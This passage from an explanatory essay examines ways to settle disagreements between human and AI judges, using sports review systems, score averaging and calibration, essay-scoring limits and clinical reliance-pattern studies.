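Economists have studied the same trade-off in organisations, in work that Berger and colleagues trace to 1986 and 1988 papers by Sah and Stiglitz. Those papers compared a polyarchy, where a proposal goes ahead if any one evaluator approves it, with a hierarchy, where every evaluator must approve it. A hierarchy lets through fewer bad proposals but rejects more good ones, so the better structure depends on how harmful each error is relative to the other. If evaluators flag cases instead of approving proposals, a polyarchy is the believe-the-positive rule and a hierarchy is the believe-the-negative rule.

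In an organisational hierarchy, the second evaluator sees only what the first has approved, so the order of evaluation affects the workload. If the AI read first under believe-the-negative, the human would read only the 675 cases it flagged instead of all 10,000. But the human would know the AI had flagged every one of them, so the readings would not be committed. If the human reads first, the human's readings stay independent, but this saves only AI readings, which cost very little.

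Polyarchies also produce more false alarms as they grow. Suppose a clinic has one human reader with a specificity of 95%, adds five automated checks with a specificity of 94% each, and recalls a person whenever any of them raises a flag. If their errors on healthy people were independent, only 0.95 × 0.94⁵, or about 70%, of healthy people would avoid a false alarm. The total is easy to miss because each check adds few false alarms when considered alone. Overlapping errors would reduce the total, but the more the checks overlap, the less each new one contributes.

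### When the more cautious answer should prevail

People who build automated systems often make caution the default. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes a design called a "Fail-Safe Union" for combining language models with written rules. Several sources judge each case, and the system adopts the strictest verdict, according to an order fixed in advance. If a source gives no answer, the system defaults to caution. The design generalises the believe-the-positive rule and usefully extends it to cases where one side gives no answer.

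Damar and Yaman had to exclude 19 of 1,075 patients because the AI's output was missing or had failed. At that rate, the AI would give no answer for about 177 of the 10,000 invented cases, and counting each as a flag would add well over 150 false alarms. Flagging them all may be right for a system that could do serious damage in a single step. For a screening programme, running the AI again would be cheaper. Handschuh and colleagues also insist on recording a failed call separately from an unclear judgment, so that a clinic can see how many of its flags come from software faults.

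Letting the more cautious answer prevail is a good rule when a false alarm has minor consequences and somebody can correct it quickly, when a missed case is serious and likely to stay hidden, and when the disputes contain a fair number of real cases. The emergency patients nearly meet these conditions. In the study, half of the CT scans took place within 73 minutes of the X-ray, and for a collapsed lung the physician alone found 50.8% of cases while the either-flags rule found 98.5%. All of these patients got a CT scan anyway, so a false alarm would have more serious consequences in a department that had to order the scan because of the flag. The household tasks tested by Shi and colleagues also suit the rule, because most of the tasks that the humans refused and the model accepted were unsafe.

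A more sensitive rule can find fewer cases when follow-up capacity is limited. Believe-the-positive sends 1,085 people for further tests, compared with 575 for the human alone. If the clinic can test only 575 and picks them at random from the longer list, it will reach about 48 of the 90 diseased people on it. The human's list includes 80 diseased people, and the clinic could test everyone on it. The clinic could avoid this loss by expanding its capacity or testing the likeliest cases first.

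It can also be unclear which answer is the cautious one. Flagging a family for investigation protects a child if the flag is right and can do serious damage if it is wrong. In criminal cases, courts usually regard a wrongful conviction as the worse error, so the cautious rule there is closer to believe-the-negative. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) cites Justice Harlan's opinion in the US case *In re Winship* (1970), which relates the standard of proof to the relative harm of convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty. A rule to flag when in doubt treats a missed case as the worse error, and the people who wrote it may not have realised they were making that choice.

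### Tennis: the machine prevails if a player asks

In sport there is usually no cautious answer, because an error in favour of one player is an error against another, and a machine can often establish the truth. Almog and colleagues study Hawk-Eye, which professional tennis began using to review line calls in March 2006. Officials call the ball in or out without seeing the machine's assessment, so their call is a committed reading. A player can challenge the call, and Hawk-Eye's result then stands. Players get two or three challenges per set and lose one only if the original call was right. Hawk-Eye reconstructs the bounce from several cameras, and its maker reports an average error of 3.6 mm.

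Players used this right sparingly. Between 2006 and 2008, they made 2,784 challenges at 35 tournaments, on about 2.6% of points. Hawk-Eye recorded where every ball landed, including at some tournaments before players could challenge, so Almog and colleagues could also count the errors that nobody challenged. Among balls landing within 100 mm of the line, the officials got 13.9 calls in 100 wrong when players could not challenge and 12.5 when they could. Challenges corrected about 3.5 of those 12.5, leaving 9.0, or nearly three-quarters of the officials' errors. If Hawk-Eye had decided every call, no errors would have remained, assuming, as the study does, that its readings were always right.

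The officials also called more close balls "in" once review was available. Before review, they wrongly called "in" about a quarter of the balls landing up to 20 mm outside the line. With review, that share was 8.6 percentage points higher, and the share of balls just inside the line that they wrongly called "out" was 4.1 points lower. Almog and colleagues link this to what happens after a reversal, and officials seem to have avoided the error that was more awkward to undo. If Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call, the point is normally over. If it overturns an "out" call, the call has already stopped the rally, and the chair umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can start another argument.

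Tournaments were not randomly assigned to have review, and when Almog and colleagues compared only events that appear in both groups, the shift was smaller and no longer distinguishable from chance. But evidence from within matches suggests the same shift. After Hawk-Eye overturned a call, officials shifted away from that type of error, and they shifted further when the overturned call was a wrong "out" call. There was no sign that officials became careless because Hawk-Eye would catch their errors, except possibly on very close serves, where their error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points.

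This is a problem for all the arithmetic on the 10,000 cases, which assumes that the human's answers stay the same whatever rule the clinic adopts. Almog and colleagues calculated Hawk-Eye's value with and without the change in the officials' calls. If both kinds of error are equally bad and corrections have no downside, the change raises that value by about 32%. If a wrong "in" call is more than about four times as bad as a wrong "out" call, the change lowers it. A radiologist who knows that her flag will lead to a recall whatever the AI answers might likewise become slower to flag. To find out, a clinic would have to measure its readers again after introducing the rule.

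### Baseball: a limited number of challenges

Major League Baseball adopted a similar arrangement in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passes through the strike zone, an area above home plate, and a ball if it doesn't. The batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge the call immediately, and a camera system then makes the final call. Each team starts a game with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

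Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, counted 8,447 challenges in the 1,974 games up to 24 August, of which 4,525, or 53.6%, overturned the umpire. For the full regular season, KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* gives 10,557 challenges, or 4.35 per game, and 5,686 overturned calls. The success rate was 59% for catchers, who crouch directly behind the plate, 49% for batters and 40% for pitchers. In mid-April, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*, players challenged 2.6% of calls. At that rate, with 54% of challenges succeeding, the machine reverses about 1.4% of calls.

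Players challenge the calls they expect to win, so a 54% overturn rate doesn't mean that umpires are wrong half the time. The rate also leaves out errors that nobody challenges, and Lee and colleagues found many unchallenged calls that the machine would have overturned. Some of this is strategy, since a failed challenge uses up one of the team's two chances, and a player may save them for a bigger moment. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026) describes how this can go wrong. With two outs, two runners on base and both challenges still available, Starling Marte of the Kansas City Royals took a called third strike that tracking data placed outside the zone. He didn't challenge, and the inning ended with both runners stranded.

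As in tennis, the umpires' own calls changed. Lee and colleagues compared 2026 with the average for 2015 to 2025, using pitches within three inches of the edge of the strike zone. For four-seam fastballs, the most common pitch in their data, the error rate fell from 27.1% to 19.9%. All of the improvement came on pitches just outside the zone, where the share wrongly called strikes fell from 41.9% to 25.0%. Umpires still wrongly called balls on about 15% of pitches just inside the zone, and for changeups, a slower pitch, that share rose from 13.3% to 18.1%. Baseball also redefined the strike zone in 2026, and Lee and colleagues judged the earlier seasons by the new zone, so some of the change probably reflects the new definition rather than the threat of a challenge. When the machine overturned a call for being too strict about the zone, the umpire became more generous at that edge for the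 rest of the game, but the effect was no longer detectable by the next game.

Korea's professional league went further in 2024 and automated every call. *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?* (2026) finds that in a system of this kind, the umpires' biases towards star batters and in two-strike counts largely disappeared. But giving a machine the final decision moves some of the argument to the definition it applies. The published rules left details open, so the study compared different readings of them with the machine's calls. Requiring only that some part of the ball touch the zone matched 98.6% of calls, and requiring the whole ball to be inside matched 93.0%. Someone had to choose between those definitions, and the choice decides about one call in eighteen. American fans seem wary of full automation. According to *Inside Baseball* (2026), 47% of the fans their league surveyed in 2024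 preferred challenges, 30% preferred human umpires and 23% preferred a machine for every pitch. Players and managers also strongly preferred challenges to full automation.

A challenge system works in sport because somebody on the field usually sees the error and wants it corrected, whichever way it went. Suppose that, in the invented set, anyone the human flags may ask for the AI's answer, and that the AI's clearance then stands. If all 410 people flagged only by the human asked, the outcome would be the same as under believe-the-negative, with 70 diseased people flagged and 95 false alarms. If a random half of them asked, there would be 75 diseased people flagged and 295 false alarms. A right of challenge for people the human cleared would move the outcome towards believe-the-positive in the same way, except that the ten diseased people in that group would have no reason to ask. A woman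 with a normal mammogram result can't see a tumour the way a batter can see that a pitch was wide. Similarly, a defendant can contest a risk score in court that is wrongly high, but nobody is in a position to contest one that is wrongly low.

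## Averaging or weighting the human and AI scores

A yes-or-no rule such as believe-the-positive treats a radiologist who is sure a scan is normal the same as one who hesitated before clearing it. If the person and the AI each give a score instead, such as a percentage, a clinic can combine the two and flag the case when the result exceeds a threshold. A confident judgment can then outweigh a hesitant one. The clinic can also set the threshold based on how harmful each kind of error is. If a missed case is as bad as *r* false alarms, the clinic should flag anyone whose chance of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + *r*), which is 50% when *r* is 1 and about 2% when *r* is 50.

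Suppose the 920 disputes in the invented set came with scores, and a combined score flags the 112 where one side was nearly sure of disease and the other only mildly disagreed. Suppose also that those 112 include 12 of the 20 diseased people in dispute but only 100 of the 900 healthy ones. The clinic then flags 82 diseased people and 195 healthy ones in total, compared with 80 and 495 for the human alone. The combined score does less harm than all four fixed rules when *r* is between about 8 and 100. Real scores may do much worse than this, as the AI's did on the 41 suspicious breast lesions that it scored low.

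### Several ways to average one case

A person watches a video and puts the chance that it is a deepfake at 30%, while an AI puts it at 80%. If the threshold is 50%, the person clears the video and the AI flags it. The plain average is (30 + 80) / 2 = 55%, so averaging the scores flags the video.

Another method averages the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The log-odds are −0.85 for 30% and 1.39 for 80%. Their average is 0.27, which converts back to about 57%. The result differs more from the plain average when one judge is nearly certain. For 50% and 99%, the plain average is 74.5% and the log-odds average is 91%. The higher figure makes sense if the 99% is justified, because moving from 90% to 99% takes far more evidence than moving from 50% to 59%. If the judge is overconfident, averaging log-odds gives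 that overconfidence more influence than the plain average does.

A weighted average gives more influence to whoever has been right more often. Suppose the person was right on 75% of earlier videos and the AI on 85%. Weighting their scores in proportion to those accuracies gives an average of about 57%. Weighting them by how far each accuracy exceeds the 50% expected from guessing gives 59%. The person would need more than 60% of the weight to bring the average below the threshold, so moderate differences in accuracy rarely change the decision.

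None of these averages accounts for how common deepfakes are. If one video in ten is fake, the person's 30% and the AI's 80% are both evidence of fakery. If the two pieces of evidence were independent, Bayes' theorem would multiply the starting odds of 1 to 9 by about 3.9 for the person's estimate and by 36 for the AI's, which gives odds of about 15 to 1, or 94%. An average can't go above 80% here. But the person and the AI watched the same video, so their evidence overlaps and 94% is too high. Someone has to measure the overlap to do better than an average.

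### Calibration and rescaling

All of this arithmetic assumes that the scores are calibrated. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) defines a judge as calibrated if the event happens in a share *p* of the cases to which the judge gives probability *p*. People often aren't calibrated. If 45% of the videos that this person rated at 30% turned out to be fake, 45% is the score to average with the AI's, and the result rises from 55% to 62.5%. If people record only "low", "medium" or "high" confidence, their past accuracy at each level can supply the probability.

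Scores also need a common scale. If a person rates cases from −3 to +3 and an AI from 0 to 1, the person's scores will dominate a raw average. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) rescaled each algorithm's scores to the range of the human ratings and then took the plain average.

Phillips and colleagues asked participants to judge whether two photographs showed the same person, using pairs chosen to be difficult. The 57 forensic facial examiners, who had up to three months to complete the test, had a median AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.68 for students. The best of four algorithms scored 0.96, and averaging its scores with a single examiner's raised the median to 1.0, which was better than averaging two examiners' scores. An algorithm that scored 0.76 alone helped an examiner about as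 much as a second examiner did. The weakest, at 0.68, added nothing. The averages ranked the pairs very well, but an examiner giving evidence in court would still need a threshold for calling a match, and rescaling the scores to a common range doesn't supply one.

### A model that estimates the overlap

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, built a model that learns how much a person's judgments and a machine's overlap. They took 1,200 photographs of 16 kinds of object, such as bears, ovens and bicycles, and distorted each to four degrees, making 4,800 images. In all, 145 people classified them and reported low, medium or high confidence. Five image-recognition networks gave a probability for each of the 16 labels. The model works as follows:

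1. For every image and label, it assumes that the person and the machine each have a hidden score. The correct label tends to get a higher score than the wrong ones, and the size of the gap represents ability. A correlation, ρ, describes how far the two judges' scores rise and fall together.
2. It converts the hidden scores into probabilities. The machine's probabilities are visible for all 16 labels, but the person's are not.
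3. It assumes that the person usually chooses the label with the highest hidden probability, with some random error.
4. It assumes that the person's stated confidence depends on where the hidden probability of the chosen label falls between a set of cut-offs.
5. It estimates the abilities, correlations and cut-offs from images with known answers, then calculates how probable each label is for a new image, given the person's label and confidence and the machine's probabilities.

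The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. In the model, combining two equally able judges multiplies a single judge's ability to separate right labels from wrong ones by √(2 / (1 + ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between them. Adding a second person to the first therefore improves that ability by about 8%, while adding an equally good machine improves it by about 20%.

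Steyvers and colleagues also compared versions of the human-machine combination that used different amounts of information. These figures are averages over the five machines.

| What the combination used | Least distorted images | Most distorted images |
|---|---:|---:|
| Labels only | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| Labels and human confidence | 90.3% | 68.6% |
| Labels and machine probabilities | 92.5% | 70.7% |
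| Labels, both kinds of confidence and a correction for habitual errors on particular labels | 93.3% | 74.8% |

The machine's probabilities helped more than human confidence, partly because the machine rated every label and the person rated only one. But a three-level confidence question is easy to add. Pairing a person with a machine helped only when the two were similarly accurate. A person paired with AlexNet, an older and weaker network, did not always beat a pair of people.

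A simpler method may work better. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, combined human and machine judgments with logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each judge votes for or against an answer, confident votes count for more, and the regression learns a weight for each judge from cases with known answers. It runs in seconds and was more accurate than the Bayesian model on the same images.

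Yáñez and colleagues then gave neuroscientists and three versions of the language model Llama 2 pairs of research abstracts, one real and one with altered results, and asked which was real. The models were slightly better than the experts, yet adding a human improved every team of models. When the regression ignored confidence, teams with a human no longer reliably beat teams without one. On the distorted images, ignoring confidence made no difference to human-machine teams, because the machines gave high probabilities even when they were wrong. Yáñez and colleagues avoided the strongest language models, since a person may have nothing to add to a vastly better partner. Models have improved a lot since Llama 2, so the result may not hold for current ones.

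### Weighted groups of doctors and language models

Doctors often don't choose from a fixed set of answers. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined free-text diagnoses of 2,133 written cases from an online training platform. Physicians had supplied 40,762 ranked lists of possible diagnoses, and five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed its five most likely diagnoses. Software matched every diagnosis to an entry in a standard medical vocabulary, so different names for one disease counted as the same answer.

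Each diagnosis then received points from every list it appeared on, equal to the weight of the list's author divided by the diagnosis's rank. Suppose a doctor with a weight of 1 lists pneumonia first and a blood clot second, and a model with a weight of 1.5 lists the clot first and pneumonia third. Pneumonia gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 points and the clot gets 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, so the clot ranks first in the combined list.

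Zöller and colleagues learned the weights from a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest, repeating this with different splits. Each judge starts with a weight of 1. After each training case, a judge who was right gains weight equal to the fraction of the group that was wrong. In a group of three, a judge who alone finds the answer gains two-thirds, two who find it gain a third each, and nobody gains if all three do.

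The five models together did better than 85% of the physicians on the cases each physician had solved. Adding one physician to any single model still improved the result. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and individual physicians named it in 30% to 38% of those. When both were wrong, they tended to give different wrong answers, so the correct diagnosis tended to gain more support when their answers were combined. The improvement was largest for the weakest model and smallest for the best, which suggests a smaller improvement with newer models. The platform's editors also chose cases partly for their teaching value, and Zöller and colleagues expect a smaller benefit in ordinary practice.

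Weighting usually beat counting everyone equally, but groups with equal weights still generally beat individual physicians and models. A hospital with no record of past accuracy could therefore start with equal weights.

### Letting confidence choose the judge

A system can use the AI's confidence to choose between the human's answer and the AI's, instead of blending their scores. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on factual accuracy ratings of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The AI rater searched the web and judged every sentence 50 times. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that reached that verdict. A group of 475 online workers rated the sentences without seeing the AI's ratings.

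The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences and the majority vote of the workers on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the workers 71.3%. Using the workers' votes on those sentences and the AI's verdict on the others gave an accuracy of 89.3%. This improvement of 1.6 percentage points over the AI alone is modest and probably slightly overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off after seeing which values worked best on the same sentences.

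People only had to judge 15% of the sentences, so this procedure takes much less human work than one that requires a committed reading of every case. However, nobody checks the AI's confident errors, which were common in the experiments by Shi and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues.

### Why no formula is always safe

Peng and colleagues proved that, for yes-or-no decisions, every fixed way of combining two judges' calibrated scores can do worse than both judges, unless it practically always follows the same one. The two sets of 1,000 invented videos below show why. In both sets, the person and the AI each score every video either 30% or 80%. The scores are the same in the two sets, and only the number of fakes in each row differs.

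| Person's score | AI's score | Videos | Fakes in set A | Fakes in set B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 30% | 400 | 150 | 50 |
| 30% | 80% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 80% | 30% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 80% | 80% | 400 | 400 | 300 |

Both judges are perfectly calibrated in both sets. In set A, for example, the person gives 30% to 500 videos, of which 150 are fake. Each judge is right on 750 videos in either set. The plain average is 55%, which is above the threshold, so it flags all 200 disputed videos, and the log-odds average does too. Both averages are therefore right on 850 videos in set B but only 650 in set A, which is worse than either judge alone. Believe-the-negative is right on 850 in set A and 650 in set B. The scores don't show which set the videos come from. The only way to find out is to check how past disputes between these two judges turned out.

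Peng and colleagues allow one exception. It is always safe to follow a calibrated judge who is completely certain, so one side can make the decisions while the other overrides only obvious errors. A confidence of 95% isn't enough, because a judge who is right 95% of the time overall may be right far less often when the other judge disagrees.

Donahue and colleagues reached a related result in 2022 for linear rules, which give each judge a weight. According to Peng and colleagues, the combination can beat both judges exactly when each is better than the other on some kinds of case. Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard. The AI is wrong on 10% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones, and the human is wrong on 20% of both, so each is wrong on 20% overall. Using the AI for easy cases and the human for hard ones reduces the error rate to 15%. Following each judge half the time on every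 case leaves the error rate at 20%, so the weights have to vary with the case. Campagner and colleagues criticize fixed weights for the same reason, since an expert judges the quality of an AI's answer case by case. Averaging scores can do better than this arithmetic implies because errors partly cancel, as they did for the face examiners, but this has to be tested before anyone relies on it.

Reliable weights require many cases with known outcomes. With only 100 diseased people, as in the invented set, an observed sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. That is too few people to tell whether the human or the AI deserves more weight for detecting disease, unless the gap between them is large. Berger and colleagues point out that simple majority voting has no weights to estimate and is surprisingly hard to beat. Where outcomes are unknown, they suggest using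 how often each person agrees with the others as a rough guide to accuracy, although this would also reward shared errors.

Weights also go out of date. Suppose the vendor updates the deepfake detector, and only 60% of the videos it now scores at 80% are fake. Averaging the person's 30% with 60% instead of 80% lowers the result from 55% to 45%, so the video that was flagged should now be cleared. A clinic or agency can prepare for an update by running the new version on old cases with known outcomes and recalculating the weights. Committed readings make this possible because the old AI could not have influenced them. Weights can also go out of date as people gain experience. Jain and colleagues found that a form of AI assistance stopped helping their raters as they gained practice, so weights learned from beginners may not suit the same people a few months later.

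### Essay scoring with a limit on the gap

Testing organisations deal with this uncertainty by averaging the two scores only when they are close. ETS, which runs the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, has a trained person score each essay on a six-point scale. Its e-rater program then scores the essay from measurable features of the writing. If the two scores closely agree, ETS averages them. If they don't, a second person scores the essay, and ETS averages the two human scores.

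If the person gives an essay 4 and the program gives it 4.4, the average is 4.2. If another essay gets 3 from the person and 4.6 from the program, a second person reads it and gives it 4. The ETS rule then drops the program's score and averages the two human scores, which gives 3.5. Averaging all three scores would give about 3.9, and averaging the closest two would give 4.3. The choice of rule moves the result by up to 0.8 points for the same three scores.

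The limit determines how much human work remains. Suppose the differences between the human and machine scores follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. A limit of half a point would send about 40% of essays to another person, a limit of one point about 10%, and a limit of a point and a half about 1%. ETS researchers recommended half a point for the GRE in 2012. The GMAT, a business-school test, replaced one of its two human readers with e-rater in 1999 and called in another person when the scores differed by more than a point. ETS researchers reported that this happened with fewer than 3% of essays, about as often as with two human readers. (The GMAT no longer includes an essay.)

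Calibration also affects that workload. A program that learns to predict human scores tends to bunch its predictions around the middle of the scale. Unless the testing organisation stretches them to match the spread of human scores, the gap between the two scores will exceed the limit most often for the best and worst essays. Extra readers will then spend their time on disagreements caused by the scale rather than the writing.

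The 2012 recommendation was to use the program only as a check, so the human score stood whenever the gap was small. ETS later moved to averaging, which evens out some of the person's random error but lets the program influence nearly every result. A candidate who learns to write long, fluent but empty essays might gain half a point from the program. If the limit allows that gap, averaging adds a quarter of a point to the final score, while using the program only as a check adds nothing. If the program overrates the essay by enough to exceed the limit, a second person reads it.

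## Asking the first person to reconsider

Fixed rules and averages settle a disagreement without anyone re-examining the case. The simplest way to have it re-examined is to show the radiologist the AI's conflicting answer and let her revise her committed reading. A yes-or-no dispute can then end in four ways, because she can keep or change her reading and be right or wrong in either case.

| | She keeps her answer | She changes her answer |
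|---|---|---|
| She was wrong, the AI was right | Error kept | Error corrected |
| She was right, the AI was wrong | Right answer kept | Right answer spoiled |

An answer she keeps leaves the results as they were, so only the changes count:

net gain = errors corrected − right answers spoiled

Let *W* be the number of disputes in which she was wrong and *R* the number in which she was right. If she corrects a share *c* of the wrong answers and changes a share *s* of the right answers to wrong ones, the net gain is *cW* − *sR*, which is positive when *c*/*s* is larger than *R*/*W*. If she gives way equally often whether or not the AI is right, then *c* = *s*, and she gains only if the AI is right in most disputes. In that case the clinic would do better still by letting the AI prevail every time. Reconsidering therefore beats both "human prevails" and "AI prevails" only if she changes her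 wrong answers more readily than her right ones.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which they aren't in screening. Among the 510 people in the invented set whom only the AI flagged, *W* is 10 and *R* is 500, so flagging them all breaks even when a missed case is as bad as 50 false alarms. If the reader looks again and is twice as likely to accept a correct flag as a wrong one, the break-even point falls to 25 false alarms per missed case.

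### Eight patterns and a theorem

A person can also change an answer that the AI agreed with. Campagner and colleagues therefore record whether the first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were each right, which gives eight combinations that they call reliance patterns.

| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Name of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental reliance |
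| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Beneficial reliance |

The names are a little confusing. "Beneficial over-reliance" is a corrected error, and "detrimental self-reliance" is an error the person kept even though the AI had the right answer.

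Campagner and colleagues say a team has "synergy" when it is more accurate than either member alone. Their main theorem concerns teams that always accept an answer both members gave. Such a team has synergy if and only if it is right in more than half of the disagreements where it sides with the person and in more than half of those where it sides with the AI.

If the team never overturns an answer that the person and the AI agree on, its answers differ from the AI's only where she kept her own answer against the AI, and from her first answers only where she switched. So the team beats the AI exactly when she keeps more right answers than errors in those disagreements, and it beats her first answers exactly when switching corrects more of her errors than it introduces. To beat both, the team only has to beat the more accurate of the two, so the first condition is enough if that is the AI,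 and the second if it is the person.

Some teams do overturn answers on which the human and the AI agreed. For synergy, the margin in each of the two conditions has to be larger than the number of correct agreed answers these teams spoil minus the number of shared errors they fix.

None of this depends on a theory of how people think, and a clinic can check it from its own records once it knows the correct answers in the disputed cases. But a clinic can't use it to predict whether its readers will meet the conditions.

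### Counts from seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues counted the patterns in seven studies in which clinicians answered, saw an AI's answer, and then gave a final answer. Five of the studies used a simulated AI, so their results depend on the error rate the researchers chose. The other two, the spinal X-ray and colorectal studies, used real AI systems.

| Study | AI | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right answers kept | Errors kept | First answers right | AI right | Final answers right |
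|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Knee MRI | Simulated | 46 | 21 | 202 | 238 | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart tracings | Simulated | 71 | 12 | 71 | 102 | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Bleeding risk in the bowel | Simulated | 376 | 75 | 410 | 649 | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Small-bowel lesions | Simulated | 184 | 61 | 336 | 350 | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Ulcerative colitis | Simulated | 174 | 141 | 494 | 345 | 83% | 80% | 84% |
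| Spinal X-rays | Real | 38 | 5 | 45 | 9 | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Colorectal lesions | Real | 827 | 540 | 954 | 251 | 77% | 73% | 80% |

The final answers were better than the first answers in all seven, but better than the AI's in only three: ulcerative colitis, spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions. In the other four, always using the AI's answer would have produced more right answers.

In the knee study, the radiologists and the AI disagreed on 507 of 1,548 answers. The AI was right in 284 of these disputes and the radiologists in 223. The radiologists changed only 67 of their disputed answers, correcting 46 errors and making 21 right answers wrong, for a net gain of 25. Where the AI had agreed with them, they made 11 right answers wrong and corrected one error, which cut the gain to 15, or about one percentage point. They kept their answers in the other 440 disputes and were wrong in 238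 and right in 202, or 46%, so the first condition of the theorem failed.

The colorectal counts come from *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022). Twenty-one endoscopists watched 504 video clips of growths in the bowel and decided whether each was an adenoma, a type that can turn into cancer. They disagreed with the AI 2,572 times. The AI was right in 1,078 of these disputes, and the endoscopists corrected their answer in 827 of them. They were right in the other 1,494 but switched to the wrong answer in 540. The net gain of 287 from disputes, plus 72 from cases where both had given the same verdict or both had failed, raised their accuracy from 76.9% to 80.2%. They benefited from being much more willing to change their answers than the knee radiologists, although they gave up more than a third of their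 right answers when the AI was wrong.

Treating this as a success for reconsidering has two problems. First, the endoscopists saw the AI's diagnosis in a second session at least two weeks after the first, so they were reading the clip afresh. Second, where their first answer was wrong and the AI's was wrong or uncertain, they still got 245 of 1,371 cases right the second time, so some of the 827 corrections would probably have happened anyway.

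The other problem is how to score the AI when its output is unclear. The device can change its label from one video frame to the next, and the endoscopists often judged its overall answer to be "uncertain". The 73% in the table counts those cases as errors. Reverberi and colleagues also had a program interpret the output. With the program's interpretation, the AI was right 79.3% of the time if "uncertain" counts as an error, and 84.5% of the time on the cases where it gave an answer. If we use the 79.3% figure, the team's advantage over the AI shrinks from about seven points to one, and the AI alone does better than the endoscopists' first answers.

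The evidence for the other two cases of synergy is not much stronger. In the ulcerative colitis study, clinicians corrected 174 errors but changed 141 right answers to wrong ones, and more than half of the total gain came from cases where both the clinician and the AI had been wrong and the clinician found the right answer on the second attempt. The nine-point gain on spinal X-rays is the largest in the table, but it is based on 288 answers.

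Campagner and colleagues explain the four failures by a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less inclined to correct it. The counts don't fit that explanation well. In all four studies, clinicians kept a wrong first answer far more often than they abandoned a right one: 238 times against 21 for knees, 102 against 12 for heart tracings, 649 against 75 for bleeding risk and 350 against 61 for small-bowel lesions. They did worse than the AI because they resisted it when it was right. The paper recommends "friction", steps that slow people down before they accept advice, but committing to an answer first was already one such step. More friction would probably have made the knee radiologists even less willing to change their answers.

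Synergy is also arithmetically harder to reach with a better AI. The person is right in fewer of the disagreements, so she has to be more selective about which answers she defends.

The colorectal study is left out here because of the gap between its sessions. In the other six, clinicians corrected 34% of their errors when the AI was right and changed 17% of their right answers to wrong ones when it was wrong. If the hypothetical reader reacted the same way, she would flag about 82 diseased people and 441 healthy ones, compared with 80 and 495 on her first reading. That is better than the human alone, however harmful a missed case is. It also does less harm than any of the fixed rules if a missed case is as bad as somewhere between 30 and 67 false alarms. But those six studies did not have 50 wrong AI flags for each correct one. A reader who kept seeing wrong flags would probably learn to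 dismiss them, and would then correct fewer than 34% of her errors.

### Why people keep their first answer

Psychologists have studied this since long before medical AI, mostly with numerical estimates. A person guesses, say, the distance between two cities, sees someone else's guess and may then revise. The standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

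The weight of advice is 0 if a person ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 sets of data from 17,296 people. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it was poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested expertise. If the two estimates are independent and equally good, moving halfway is best, so people usually move too little. Age, gender and culture made no difference.

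That shortfall can leave a yes-or-no answer unchanged. In the earlier example, a person put the chance of a deepfake at 30% and the AI put it at 80%. If she moves 37% of the way towards the AI's figure, she reaches 48.5% and still clears the video. Had she taken the plain average, 55%, she would have flagged it. Someone who saw only her yes-or-no answer would conclude that she had ignored the AI, although she had moved more than a third of the way towards it.

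Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called this tendency egocentric discounting. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes two mechanisms that could produce it. People anchor on their first estimate and adjust too little, and they know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. The second applies strongly to a radiologist whose AI marks a shadow with only a box and a number, because she remembers why she dismissed the shadow but doesn't know why the AI flagged it.

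How much people discount advice also depends on confidence and trust. In the first of three studies in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur*, people were confident in their own estimates, trusted the adviser little and gave the advice a weight of only 0.24. They discounted advice less when the researchers lowered their confidence, and also when their trust rose.

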